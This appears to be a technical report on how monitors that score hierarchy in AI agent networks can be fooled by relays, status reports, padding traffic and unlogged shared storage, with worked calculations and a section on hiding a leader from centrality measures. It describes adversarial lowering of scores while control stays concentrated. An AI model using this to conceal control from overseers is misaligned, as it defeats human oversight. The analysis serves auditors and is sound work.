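# Gaming hierarchy measures of AI agent networks: relays, return messages, padding traffic and unlogged channels

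## What a hierarchy monitor records and what it is meant to detect

A hierarchy monitor is a program that builds a graph from the logs of a group of AI agents and uses it to measure how far a few agents direct the rest. The agents are large language models that run in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning a step, acting through software tools, observing the outcome and starting again. Organisations increasingly run such agents in groups, where some hand out tasks and others carry them out.

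Whoever is responsible for a group of AI agents may need to know who directs it, either to stop the right agent when something goes wrong or to find out whether one agent has more influence than anyone intended. Most overseers don't have time to read every message, so a single hierarchy score is appealing. A hierarchy score is any number that should rise as control becomes more concentrated or more layered. Because the score describes a graph rather than control itself, it can fall while the same agent continues to direct all the others.

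### From logs to a graph

An interaction graph is a network whose nodes are agents and whose directed edges are messages or other acts by which one agent can affect another. *MOC* (2026), a paper on communication between language-model agents, uses the standard form, in which an edge from agent i to agent j means that information flows from i to j. It represents these edges in an adjacency matrix, a table of ones and zeros with a one in row i and column j wherever there is an edge from i to j. A monitor has only the logged graph, which is the part of the interaction graph that its records capture. The people who set up those records make several choices before anyone computes a score.

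One choice is what to count as a node. *EAIR* (2026), a paper on interaction risks in company agent systems, counts tools and documents as well as agents. *ForestBench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing agent teams, makes every action a node. Since an action can only use information that already exists, all the edges point forward in time and no cycle can form. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) defines its graph in a similar way, so two agents that interact repeatedly produce new nodes each time.

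Scoring a hierarchy of agents from a graph of that sort requires merging all of an agent's actions into one node. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026), a proposal for a common graph format for agent runs, lists this merging among the four operations that reduce its own, fuller graph of a run to the kinds of graph that other researchers have published. Merging can create cycles. If a lead instructs a worker at ten o'clock and the worker replies at five past, the graph of actions has two edges running forward in time, but the merged graph has a loop between the two agents. The same log can therefore produce a graph with no cycles or a great many, depending on whether the monitor's designer uses nodes for actions or for agents.

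The monitor's designer must also decide how to assign direction to edges. If a lead asks a worker how many files are in a folder and the worker replies with a number, a monitor that records only orders will draw one edge, from lead to worker, while one that records information will draw an edge each way. Both flows are normal in a chain of command. *Why we live in hierarchies* (Zafeiris and Vicsek, 2017), a quantitative treatise on animal and human groups, describes armies, churches and schools as structures in which orders run down the edges while requests and information run up.

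Edges can also carry weights, such as the number of messages or their total length. A five-word order may lead to a five-page report, so if edges are weighted by length, most of the weight can fall on those running from subordinates to superiors.

The shape of the graph also depends on the time window, the stretch of log that goes into it. Zafeiris and Vicsek note that the same pigeons form one ranking when they feed and an entirely different one when they fly. Agents may do the same. If a group gives the director's role to a different member each day, an accurate graph of one day will look steep, while an equally accurate graph of a month will look flat.

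### What the logs leave out

Logging an edge between two agents usually depends on software at both ends. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes how the sender's software attaches an identifier to the message, and the receiver's software restores it and records that the two events are linked. If either side lacks this function, the log contains both events but no edge between them.

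*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault detection, illustrates what a well-equipped system records. A typical run leaves from tens to a few hundred entries, called spans, which cover agent activity, model calls, tool calls, memory and delegations from one agent to another. Spans are nested to show which operation contains which, so the record looks like a tree even when the agents are equals. A monitor that treated nesting as evidence of command would find a hierarchy in every run.

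Many systems record less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a shared specification, still in development, for tracing software, requires an agent's identifier only where one applies and its name only where one is available. Message text and system instructions (the standing orders that a developer gives a model) are opt-in. A log that follows the convention can therefore show only that somebody invoked an agent, without the agent's name or any message text.

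Shared memory is also a monitoring gap. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), telemetry captures snapshots of memory but not which agent changed it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds few record formats that cover messages, memory reads and writes, tool calls and changes to the outside world together. Even complete logs may be scattered. The Australian report *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that the deliberation behind a decision is spread over many agents' contexts and handoffs, so no single log holds all of it.

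The most serious gap is that a trace records which agent acted and in what order, Zhao writes, but not what each step relied on. He therefore grades every dependency edge by the evidence for it. An edge is observed if the trace shows the access, declared if extra logging supplies it, and inferred if it rests on an assumption. The crudest such assumption is that each step used every earlier step. Even an observed edge proves only that two steps accessed the same resource.

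Zhao also tested whether such edges carry information. In six collections of agent runs, he tried to predict which runs failed, first from the dependency edges he had recovered and then from fake edges that kept each step's number of dependencies but changed which earlier steps it depended on. After correction for multiple tests, the recovered edges did not predict failure better than the fake ones in any collection. Zhao calls this result narrow, and it concerns failure rather than control, but it is a reason not to trust a graph just because its edges look reasonable.

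A partial remedy is to check whether the receiver took anything from a message. Chen and colleagues compute an "uptake" figure, the share of edges on which the similarity in meaning between the sender's text and the receiver's text exceeds a fixed threshold. This catches some ignored messages, but because it measures only similarity, an agent that parrots its input will score high and the one-word order "stop" may score low.

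### Effective control and the thirteen-agent tree

Zafeiris and Vicsek define one unit as dominant over another "to the extent of its ability to influence behaviour of the other". This report uses "effective control" in the same sense, to mean an agent's power to change what other agents do, by any route. Hierarchy in a graph, by contrast, depends on which agents can reach which others by following edges, how many layers the graph has, and how unevenly its links are distributed.

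The cases that follow all use the same small network, in which one director instructs three leads and each lead instructs three workers. The network has thirteen agents in three layers and twelve edges, three from the director and nine from the leads, all pointing down. The director can reach twelve agents, each lead can reach three, and a worker can reach none. We also assume that the director really is in charge, so that changing its instructions would change the work of all twelve others.

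The measures give different rankings even on this tidy graph. Counting links puts the leads, with four each (one in, three out), above the director, who has three. Reachability puts the director first. Zafeiris and Vicsek say that whether a layered network is more hierarchical than a star, with one centre linked to everyone, depends on the context. They also say that no measure is accepted by everyone for all cases.

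Control can also change while the graph stays the same. Suppose the leads keep receiving the director's instructions but stop following them and set the workers' tasks themselves. The group now has three bosses, but the graph still has the same twelve edges.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that a hierarchy written into a prompt is poor evidence of who runs a group of agents. The groups spent twelve hours building a fantasy game. Some groups' prompts made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, others assigned fixed roles, and others only told the agents to form teams. The prompts made little difference, and the games were bad in all three versions. Anthropic assessed the games and how the agents merged code, but not whose instructions they followed, so the result does not show that the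 chief executives were powerless.

The opposite case is an agent or component that has control without being formally in charge. Montes (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Evaluated for Structural Governability*, describes a hypothetical system that passes every benchmark while all its important planning goes through one memory module that nobody can inspect. This is a position paper without peer review, but its point about measurement is sound. A user can be nominally in control after real control has moved elsewhere.

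There are four ways in which a score and control can part:

- A relay passes on another agent's instructions without deciding their content, so the links gather around the messenger and not around the agent that decides.
- A return edge runs from a lower agent to a higher one, as a status report does, and closes a cycle that makes the two look like equals.
- Padding consists of messages that add traffic without affecting what anyone does, which shifts any score that counts messages.
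- An unlogged channel is a route of influence that the monitor does not record as an edge, so the control that runs through it never enters the score.

### Why a low score does not prove intent

None of these patterns needs a schemer. Ordinary engineering produces all four, and it is easiest to see on the tree.

Each acknowledgement is logged as an edge from the recipient back to the sender. If each of the twelve recipients confirms its instruction, the logged graph has twelve edges down and twelve up, and every agent can reach every other, even though no agent's authority has changed.

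A message queue is a program that stores messages until the recipient is ready for them, so it acts as a relay. If all instructions pass through one queue and the monitor counts it as a node, the queue has more links than any agent in the group, even though it makes no decisions.

Retries look like padding in a message log. Suppose a network sends 12 instructions, three of them from the director, but one lead has a bad connection to a worker and sends the same instruction 88 more times. The director's share of the messages drops from 25 to 3 per cent, and a monitor that weights edges by message count will report that the lead is at the centre of the group. Anthropic saw far more traffic than this, with no deception involved, when its agents had to share a job queue of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They sent automatic requests up to 30 times a second, and one run produced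 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs.

Shared storage is the most common unlogged channel. If the director writes the day's tasks into a file that the three leads read, a log of direct messages misses those three edges and keeps the other nine. It then shows three separate teams of four, with the director as a thirteenth agent that talks to no one. Agents can also influence each other this way without a plan or orders. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, agents with no direct channel still matched each other's prices to the penny because they could all read a public board of listings.

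So a low score does not prove that a group is flat, or that anyone tried to hide the hierarchy if the group is steep.

### Goodhart's law

People who gain from a low hierarchy score may lower it deliberately. Goodhart pressure is the incentive to change a measured number without changing the thing it stands for. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such collapses. It starts with a regulator who cannot measure a true goal G, and so accepts only those states of a system in which a substitute M reaches some threshold. Here, G is how widely control is spread, and M can be one minus the hierarchy score, on a scale from zero to one. An auditor who approves only groups with a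 low score is selecting for high M.

The regressional variant can occur without anyone doing anything wrong. M equals G plus noise, so a very high M probably reflects some luck as well as real dispersal of control. Every acknowledgement and every gap in the logs adds to that noise, and the stricter the limit, the more noise contributes to the scores of the approved groups. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice of measure avoids this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, treats it as the easiest variant to beat, since one can use Bayes' rule to discount a good result by the known size of the error. The two views are compatible, but an auditor can apply this discount only after learning the size of the error, which requires measuring control in some other way on at least a sample of groups.

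The kind of error also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a later attempt at a full mathematical treatment, cites work in which the law holds or fails depending on how often extreme errors occur compared with extreme values of the goal. This is a problem for hierarchy scores because a single missing channel can cause an extreme error by removing the director from the graph.

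Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A hierarchy score may track control quite well among agents that work by direct message but fail to track it among agents that work through shared files. Selecting for ever lower scores favours the designs with shared files.

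In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, an intervention breaks the link between the goal and the metric. Two of the three forms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe closely fit hierarchy monitoring. In the first, someone intervenes on an intermediary between the goal and the metric, which here is the logged graph. For example, if a company stops keeping one type of record to save storage, the score changes but control does not. In the second, someone manipulates the metric directly, as when a teacher alters grades instead of teaching. The third form, an intervention on a common cause of the goal and the metric, matters less here because none of the four departures depends on one.

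The adversarial variant requires a second party with goals of its own. It includes the cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In the cobra effect, a regulator ties an incentive to a metric, and the other party finds that it can change the metric through a factor the regulator had assumed was fixed. A rule that no agent system may launch with a score above some limit is one such incentive. If a designer finds that more status reports lower the score, they may add them and believe they have met the requirement, without meaning to conceal anything. Adversarial misalignment is the harsher case, in which designers or agents want control to stay where it is, know what the auditor will measure, and act on that knowledge.

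The right fix for a measure depends on whether its errors come from noise or from deliberate gaming. Better logging and realistic estimates of error help against noise, but they help much less against a party that studies the measure and changes its behavior in response.

### The test of a measure

The cases that follow apply the same test to every measure. A measure fails if its score changes when control does not, or if its score stays the same when control changes.

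The thirteen-agent tree can be used to test each half. If the twelve acknowledgements are added and the director stays in charge, the score should not change. If the acknowledgements are then removed and the leads ignore the director, the score should change. Both halves are necessary because a monitor that always printed 0.5 would pass the first test.

The second trial is harder because the obedient and disobedient leads can exchange the same number of messages with the same agents at the same times. When they do, no score computed from those records alone can separate the two groups. The auditor then needs an intervention test, which means removing or altering an agent or a message and observing whether the other agents act differently.

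## Return messages: how cycles bring hierarchy scores to zero

A worker's routine status report is enough to make several well-known hierarchy scores fail the first half of that test. The report is a return edge, and it closes a cycle (a route that follows the arrows and ends where it began). The cycle lowers the score, although the director is as much in charge as before.

### Four scores

David Krackhardt, who studied informal organisation inside companies, proposed one of the oldest hierarchy scores in 1994. His ideal hierarchy is a connected graph in which everyone except the boss has exactly one superior, which LibreTexts' *Krackhardt's Graph Theoretical Dimensions of Hierarchy* calls an out-tree. The hierarchy score is one of four numbers that measure how far a real group departs from that ideal. *Random walk hierarchy measure* (Czégel and Palla, 2018) gives the formula, which uses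 two counts. C is the number of pairs of agents in which at least one can reach the other by following edges, and A is the number of those pairs in which only one can reach the other.

Krackhardt's hierarchy = A / C

Flow hierarchy, which Luo and Magee (2010), in *Detecting Evolving Patterns of Self-Organizing Networks by Flow Hierarchy Measurement*, introduced, counts edges instead of pairs:

Flow hierarchy = edges that lie on no cycle / all edges

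The *flow hierarchy* function in NetworkX, a Python library for network analysis, computes this without tracing every cycle. It first finds the strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. An edge lies on a cycle exactly when both of its ends are in the same group.

Global reaching centrality comes from Mones, Vicsek and Vicsek (2012), in *Hierarchy measure for complex networks*. For each agent i, let R(i) be the share of the other agents that i can reach. With N agents, and with Rmax as the highest share that any of them has,

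Global reaching centrality = sum of (Rmax − R(i)) over all agents / (N − 1)

It equals 1 for a star, where only the centre can reach anybody, and 0 when everyone reaches the same number of agents.

Trophic incoherence comes from ecology, where a trophic level is a species' height in a food web. MacKay, Johnson and Sansom (2020), in *How directed is a directed network?*, revised the idea to work on any directed network, including one where every node has incoming edges. Each node n gets a level h(n), and ideally each edge goes up exactly one level. For an edge from m to n with weight w, the misfit is w × (h(n) − h(m) − 1)².

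Trophic incoherence = smallest possible total misfit / total edge weight

The levels are the numbers that minimize the total misfit, found by solving one set of linear equations. Incoherence is 0 when every edge goes up exactly one level and 1 when all connected nodes are on the same level. Unlike the other three scores, it is higher for flatter groups.

Papers also differ on which end of the hierarchy is the top. *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) describes low-level nodes as upstream, with influence over the rest, while *Strong Connectivity in Real Directed Networks* (2022) puts high-level nodes at the top, like carnivores in a food web. We follow the first convention because the agent in charge has the lowest level in a graph of orders.

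### Adding reports to the tree

In the thirteen-agent tree, the director can reach twelve agents and each of the three leads can reach three. All 12 + 9 = 21 connected pairs are one-way, so Krackhardt's hierarchy is 21/21 = 1. None of the 12 edges lies on a cycle, so flow hierarchy is 12/12 = 1. Global reaching centrality compares the share of other agents that each agent can reach, which is 1 for the director, 0.25 for each lead and 0 for each worker. The three leads fall short of the director by 0.75 each and the nine workers by 1 each. These differences total 11.25, and dividing by 12 gives 0.9375. With the agents at levels 0, 1 and 2, every edge spans exactly one level, so incoherence is 0.

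Now suppose one worker sends one report directly to the director. The director, that worker and the worker's lead then form a cycle, so all three can reach every other agent in the network.

- There are 39 connected pairs: 3 inside the cycle, 30 between its members and the other ten agents, and 6 between the two remaining leads and their workers. Only the 3 inside the cycle are mutual, so Krackhardt's hierarchy is 36/39 = 0.923.
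- Three of the 13 edges lie on the cycle, so flow hierarchy is 10/13 = 0.769.
- The two other leads still fall short by 0.75 each and the eight silent workers by 1 each. Global reaching centrality is 9.5/12 = 0.792.

If all nine workers report, every agent can reach every other, so all 78 pairs are mutual, all 21 edges lie on cycles, and all thirteen agents have a reach of 1. The scores are then 0/78, 0/21 and 0/12.

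| Messages added to the twelve orders | Krackhardt | Flow | Global reaching | Trophic incoherence, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0 |
| One worker reports to the director | 0.923 | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.23 |
| One worker from each team reports | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.60 |
| All nine workers report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| All twelve recipients acknowledge their orders to the sender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

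The director gives the same twelve-agent group the same instructions in every row. An auditor who approved only groups with a global reaching centrality under 0.6 would reject the first two versions and approve the rest.

### Why reachability scores jump

Reachability is yes-or-no, so one short report is enough to open a route from a worker to the director. Every order the director ever gave extends that route to the rest of the group. By sending a single message, the worker in the second row of the table goes from reaching nobody to reaching all twelve others.

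Some network scientists don't regard this as a fault. Czégel and Palla list it among the things a good measure should do. They argue that a ring of agents has no hierarchy, but cutting one link turns it into a chain, which is hierarchical, so the score should jump. Mones and colleagues likewise give two nodes equal rank if they have edges in both directions. Both positions are reasonable if an edge means that one node affects the other, but a message log doesn't establish that. The director may never read the workers' reports, and even if it does, the workers don't gain the power to give each other orders.

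Larger networks behave similarly. Mones and colleagues built random trees of 2,000 nodes and added edges, requiring some to run downwards and letting the rest run in any direction. A tree alone scored about 0.997. The average score was 0.775 when nine in ten of the added edges had to run downwards, and 0.29 when half had to.

Mones and colleagues also scored real organisations. An email-based network of 156 people at Enron, the American energy company, scored 0.038, slightly below the 0.044 they got by shuffling its links at random. Enron had a chief executive and a chain of command. The low score doesn't contradict this, because the network's edges represent trust, not orders, but it does show how little of a formal hierarchy may survive in a graph where most people write back. Mones and colleagues connect the low scores of such networks to their many loops.

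### Weighted scores slide

Trophic incoherence responds more gradually because an edge pulls on the levels only as hard as its weight allows. To see this, give each order a weight of 1 and each of the nine reports a weight of r. Fix the director at level 0. The leads are all in the same position, so they share a level a, and the workers share a level b. The total misfit is then

3(a − 1)² + 9(b − a − 1)² + 9r(b + 1)²

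where the terms stand for the director's orders, the leads' orders and the reports. It is smallest when 4a = 3b − 2 and (1 + r)b − a = 1 − r. With equal weights, r is 1, which gives a = −0.8 and b = −0.4. The misfit is 16.2, the total weight is 21, and the incoherence is 16.2/21 = 0.77. The same steps for other weights give:

| Weight of a report (order = 1) | Incoherence | Director's level | Leads' level | Workers' level |
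|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0 | −1.20 | −0.93 |

With light reports the score is worse than it should be, but the order of the agents is right. At equal weights the director has already dropped to last place, because it sends three messages and receives nine. At ten times the weight of an order, the incoherence is only 0.19, which suggests a steep hierarchy, and the group is indeed steep on paper, except that the director is at the bottom of it. (The leads stay a little ahead of the workers at every weight, so the order is not a complete mirror image.)

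If a report weighs r times as much as an order, the incoherence is 27r / ((1 + 4r)(4 + 3r)). The leads move ahead of the director once r exceeds 0.2, and the workers do so once it exceeds 0.5. Incoherence peaks at about 0.82, when r is about 0.58, then falls. An incoherence of 0.45 can therefore mean that r is 0.1 and the director comes first, or that r is 3.3 and the director comes last. This ambiguity arises because reversing every edge in a network leaves its incoherence unchanged, which MacKay and colleagues count as an advantage. Anyone who uses the score should print the levels next to it to show which case applies.

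The result therefore depends mostly on the choice of weights. Weighting messages by length can easily move the director to the bottom of the hierarchy, and weighting by message count lets retries distort the levels. Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, used counts to follow a simulated population of foraging agents, with each weight recording how often one agent had picked another as its group's speaker. They called a hierarchy stable only if its median incoherence was below 0.45 and the runs agreed closely. Our tree's incoherence would be just below that limit (0.449 before rounding) if reports had a tenth of the weight of orders, and far above it if the weights were equal.

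Weighted levels have an advantage over reachability scores in dense networks. MacKay and colleagues analysed trade between sectors of the American and Saudi economies, where every sector both buys from and sells to every other, so all three reachability scores would be zero. Incoherence was 0.63 for the United States and 0.46 for Saudi Arabia, and the levels still separated key suppliers, such as finance, from sectors that mostly buy from others, such as construction.

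They also prove that incoherence reaches 1 only if the network is balanced, meaning that each node sends out as much weight as it takes in. The nine direct reports don't balance the tree. It becomes balanced if all twelve recipients send an acknowledgement to the agent that instructed them, and each acknowledgement weighs as much as an order. Incoherence is then exactly 1, and all thirteen agents share one level. If each acknowledgement weighs a tenth as much as an order, incoherence drops to 0.33 and the director returns to the top level.

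Adding weights to a reachability score doesn't have the same effect. NetworkX accepts edge weights for flow hierarchy, but with nine reports every edge is still on a cycle, so the result is 0 however light the reports are. Mones and colleagues define a weighted global reaching centrality, in which an agent's reach includes, for each agent it can reach, the average weight of the edges along the way. If reports weigh 0.1, the director's reach is 1, a lead's is 0.8 and a worker's is about 0.61, and the score is 0.34. As the reports' weight approaches zero, the score rises only to 0.38, and it returns to 0.94 only when the reports are removed. A worker's route to another worker consists of one report and two full-weight orders, so the average stays high even when the report's weight is close to zero.

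### Collapsing the cycles

One repair is to treat each cycle as a single unit and measure the hierarchy among the units. *Hierarchy depth in directed networks* (Suchecki and Hołyst, 2013) calls this loop collapse. The method replaces the nodes on a cycle with one complex node, which leaves a graph without cycles, and then counts the graph's layers.

On the thirteen-agent tree, the workers start at depth 2. After one report, the director, the reporting worker and its lead merge into one node. The lead's other two workers are now one step below the merged node, while the remaining six are still two steps below, so the average depth of the bottom layer is 1.75. Once all nine workers have reported, the whole group is one node with a depth of 0. Merging removes the cycles, but it also removes the difference between the director and everyone else, which the score was meant to measure. Suchecki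 and Hołyst found the same in random networks. As they added edges, a core of interlocking loops grew until it contained almost the whole network.

It may still be useful as a first step, because it shows the auditor which agents are on cycles, which are plainly subordinate, and so where to look more closely.

Suchecki and Hołyst also define a rooted depth, the shortest distance from a chosen root, which ignores loops. If an auditor names the director as the root, the leads are at depth 1 and the workers at depth 2, no matter how many reports come back. But the auditor has to know already who is in charge. If the auditor named a worker as the root with all nine reports in the log, the director would be at depth 1, the leads at depth 2 and the other workers at depth 3, a deeper hierarchy than the real one.

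### Following the clock

Another repair uses the time of each message. A time-respecting path is a route whose edges happen in chronological order, so a message sent at eleven can't influence an order given at nine. Suppose the director instructs the leads at nine, the leads instruct the workers at ten, and all nine workers report to the director at eleven. The director can reach all twelve other agents. A lead can reach its three workers and, through them, the director. A worker can reach only the director.

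Global reaching centrality recovers to 0.854, not far below its original value. Krackhardt's hierarchy recovers less, to 9/21 (0.43), because the director and every other agent can still reach each other. Flow hierarchy remains at 0 because two successive orders followed by a report form a cycle in chronological order.

This works for only one round. If the director gives new orders at noon and the leads pass them on at one o'clock, a worker's report at eleven can reach the director, then the leads, then all the other workers. Over the period from nine to one, all the scores are zero again. Splitting the log into shorter periods helps only if the cuts fall in the right places. For the same group doing the same work, the global reaching centrality is 0.854 in a log from nine to eleven, but 0.19 in a log from eleven to one o'clock, which begins with the reports.

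To use this method, an auditor needs clocks that agree across machines and a way to tell where one round of work ends and the next begins. Real groups may have no clear boundary between rounds, because the leads work at different speeds. Chronological order also doesn't prove that a report affected the next instruction, since the director may have written the noon orders the day before.

### Sending walkers back to the source

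Czégel and Palla take a different approach. They imagine walkers who start at every node and move backwards along the edges, towards wherever the messages came from. If instructions flow down from one source, the walkers gather there. From node j, a walker moves to a node i that sends to j with a probability of

(1 / number of edges into j) × (1 / number of edges out of i)

and otherwise stays put. Every node receives new walkers at each step, and older ones lose weight, so that a walker counts for about 37 per cent of its original weight after four steps. The hierarchy score is the standard deviation of the final density of walkers divided by its mean.

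The random-walk measure was designed for another purpose, to tell one cycle-free network from another. Krackhardt's hierarchy and flow hierarchy both equal 1 for a chain, a star and a tree. With thirteen nodes, the random-walk score is 1.62 for our tree, 1.27 for a chain and 1.01 for a star. The tree scores highest, which fits the usual picture of a hierarchy as a pyramid. In the tree, the director holds about half of the walkers.

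Return edges lower this measure's score gradually, to 1.04 after one report and 0.52 after nine, but a single report is enough to make the ranking wrong. The worker who sent it then holds the most walkers, at 26 per cent, followed by its lead with 23 per cent and the director with 13. The only edge into the director comes from that worker, so every walker that reaches the director goes straight on to the worker and tends to stay there. When all nine workers report, each lead holds 14 per cent of the walkers, slightly more than the director.

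Giving reports less weight than orders leaves the score at 0.52. In the weighted version, Czégel and Palla replace the two fractions with an edge's share of the weight coming into j and its share of the weight going out of i. The director receives only reports and the workers send only reports, so those shares stay the same however much a report weighs relative to an order.

### Separating orders from reports

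The last and most direct repair is for the monitor to label each message as an order or a report and compute the score from the orders alone. If the labels are correct, the scored network is a tree again, and the scores return to 1, 1, 0.9375 and an incoherence of 0, however many reports the workers send.

To graph only orders, the monitor must read messages, or at least trust a field that gives their type, and many logs contain neither the text nor the field. A graph of orders also leaves out influence that travels upwards. If the director always does what one worker's reports recommend, that worker has a good deal of effective control that the graph will not show.

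Labels are also sometimes wrong, and a reachability score is very sensitive to such errors. If the monitor mistakes one of the nine reports for an order, the scores drop to 0.923, 0.769 and 0.792, the same as when one worker reports and the messages are not separated. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one such mistake in a single round is 37 per cent. Collecting more data increases the risk, because one mislabelled message is enough to create an edge. Over twenty rounds, each worker has a 64 per cent chance of acquiring a false edge to the director, so about six of the nine return edges should reappear on average.

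The opposite mistake is to classify orders as updates, which can remove the director from the order graph. This could happen if the director phrased its three instructions politely ("the client would like the report by Friday"). The graph would then split into the same three teams as when the director leaves its orders in a shared file. Global reaching centrality falls to 0.21, but Krackhardt's hierarchy and flow hierarchy stay at 1 and incoherence stays at 0, because each team is perfectly hierarchical. A reader therefore can't tell from those three scores that the most important agent is missing.

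Weighting the edges reduces the effect of occasional labelling mistakes. If an auditor runs the 5 per cent classifier over many rounds and weights each edge by the number of messages labelled as orders, the false edges end up about a twentieth as heavy as the real ones. Trophic incoherence is then around 0.28 and the director still comes first. This depends on the mistakes being random. A worker whose template for status reports begins with "Please review" may have all of its reports labelled as orders, and its edge to the director will then be as heavy as any edge from the director. Some messages also belong under both labels, such as "The first part is done, and I need the budget before I can start the second", which reports progress and tells the director what to do next.

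## Relays: an experiment on hiding the leader of a network

A relay can mislead a monitor without creating a cycle. If the director of the thirteen-agent tree sends its instructions through a message queue, every edge still points down, and the scores from the previous section hardly change. But the relay distorts the ranking of the agents, because the queue now has the links that the director used to have. An auditor who wants to know which agent is in charge, and not only how steep the hierarchy is, will probably use a centrality, a score for a single node's importance in a graph.

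### Four centralities

Degree centrality is the number of links a node has. In a directed graph, a monitor can also count only the outgoing links, which gives the out-degree.

Closeness centrality is higher for nodes that are near all the others. The distance between two nodes is the smallest number of links that joins them, and with N nodes,

Closeness = (N − 1) / sum of the distances to all other nodes

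Betweenness centrality measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. It is the sum, over all pairs of other nodes, of the share of shortest paths between them that pass through the node.

Eigenvector centrality gives more credit for links to important neighbours. Each node's score is proportional to the total score of its neighbours:

λ × score of a node = sum of its neighbours' scores

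Here λ is the same for every node and as large as possible. (In the language of matrices, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix and the scores form its eigenvector.)

If we ignore the direction of the edges, as most of the experiments below do, the director of the tree scores highest on three of the four centralities, and the leads score highest on the fourth, degree. The director's closeness is 0.57, against 0.46 for a lead. It lies on the path between 48 of the 66 pairs of other agents, while a lead lies on the path between 30. A lead's eigenvector score is 82 per cent of the director's.

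However, the direction of the edges matters a lot. In a graph of orders, the director's betweenness is zero because nobody else's instructions pass through it, while each lead scores 3. An auditor who uses betweenness to find the boss in such a graph will always miss an agent at the top. Eigenvector centrality doesn't work at all, because λ can only be zero in a directed graph without cycles.

### One relay, then three

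Suppose an engineer puts one relay between the director and the leads. The director's out-degree falls from 3 to 1. The relay lies on all 12 shortest paths from the director to the leads and workers, and each lead lies on the 6 shortest paths from the director and the relay to its three workers. Global reaching centrality falls only from 0.94 to 0.88, Krackhardt's hierarchy and flow hierarchy stay at 1, and trophic incoherence stays at 0.

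Engineers often run several copies of such a component so that work can continue if one fails. With three relays, each able to pass the director's instructions to any lead, the director again has three outgoing links. The relays share the director's 12 routes equally, so each carries 4. Each lead now carries 12, because the director and all three relays reach its three workers through it. The leads therefore have the highest betweenness, although they have no more authority than before. Global reaching centrality falls to 0.80. In both versions, the hierarchy is one layer deeper than it was without relays.

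The following table gives the director's rank. The four centralities ignore direction, and the last column ranks agents by how many others they can reach through chains of orders.

| Network | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness | Eigenvector | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relay (13 agents) | 4th | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| One relay (14 nodes) | Joint last | 5th | Joint last | 5th | 1st |
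| Three relays (16 nodes) | 7th | 7th | 7th | 7th | 1st |

A relay decides nothing, so the director has as much control in the last row as in the first. All four centralities therefore fail the first half of the test. With one relay, the director has a single link and lies on no path between other agents, just like a worker.

Reachability, which did very badly with return messages, still ranks the director first here, but only by one node. The single relay can reach 12 nodes, and the director can reach those 12 plus the relay. If the relay acknowledges the director's messages, it can reach the director too, and they tie.

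It is still useful to find the relay. A component that carries every instruction can lose, delay or alter them, and an auditor may want to protect it for that reason alone. The mistake is to conclude that it is the boss. (Switching it off doesn't settle the matter either, and removal tests are harder to read when several relays run in parallel.)

### Hiding the most central person

The best-known study of this problem is about networks of people. In *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) asked whether a network's leader could drop in the centrality rankings without losing influence. They wrote for members of the public who want privacy and for security agencies that want to know how far to trust their own tools.

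Their method replaces a direct link with indirect ones. The leader gives up its link to one neighbour, and that neighbour gains links to some of the leader's other contacts, who can pass things on. Losing the link lowers the leader's degree, and the new links raise the degrees of the people around it. The leader's closeness and betweenness can't end up higher than they started.

An engineer could make the same change to the thirteen-agent tree for an ordinary reason. If the first and third leads share a database, for example, it may be convenient to send the third lead's instructions through the first. This replaces the link between the director and the third lead with a link between the two leads. If link direction is ignored, the director falls from first to second place in closeness and betweenness and to third in eigenvector centrality. The first lead ranks first on all three measures,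 although it only forwards messages.

Waniek and colleagues measured influence with two standard models of how something spreads through a network. Both start with the leader as the only active node and proceed in rounds.

- In the Independent Cascade model, each newly active node has one chance to activate each inactive neighbour. The experiments set the probability at 0.15 for every link.
- In the Linear Threshold model, each node draws a random threshold and becomes active when at least that many of its neighbours are active.

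The leader's influence on another node is the probability that the node ends up active. Waniek and colleagues estimated it by running the random process many times, then added up the estimates for the whole network.

They tried the method on three terrorist networks, those behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 2002 Bali bombing and the 2004 Madrid train bombings. They also used fragments of Facebook, Twitter and Google+ with 61 to 786 members, and three kinds of computer-generated network. In each network, they took the node with the best combined rank on degree, closeness and betweenness as the leader, and applied the method several times in a row. Each application could change two, three or four links.

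The leader's rank fell, and it fell further when each application could change more links. The effect on the leader's influence was less predictable. Waniek and colleagues highlight the Madrid network, a Facebook fragment and a set of generated networks, each under both models of influence. With four changes at a time, the leader kept or increased its influence in four of these six cases. Waniek and colleagues also show that two applications to the 11 September network could disguise the leading position of Mohamed Atta, one of the ringleaders.

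In every experiment, the leader was a node that the centralities already ranked near the top at the start, which limits how useful the results are to an auditor. They show how easily such a node can hide, but not how often centralities identify the real leader. Measuring that would require independent knowledge of who was in charge.

### Simulated influence and real control

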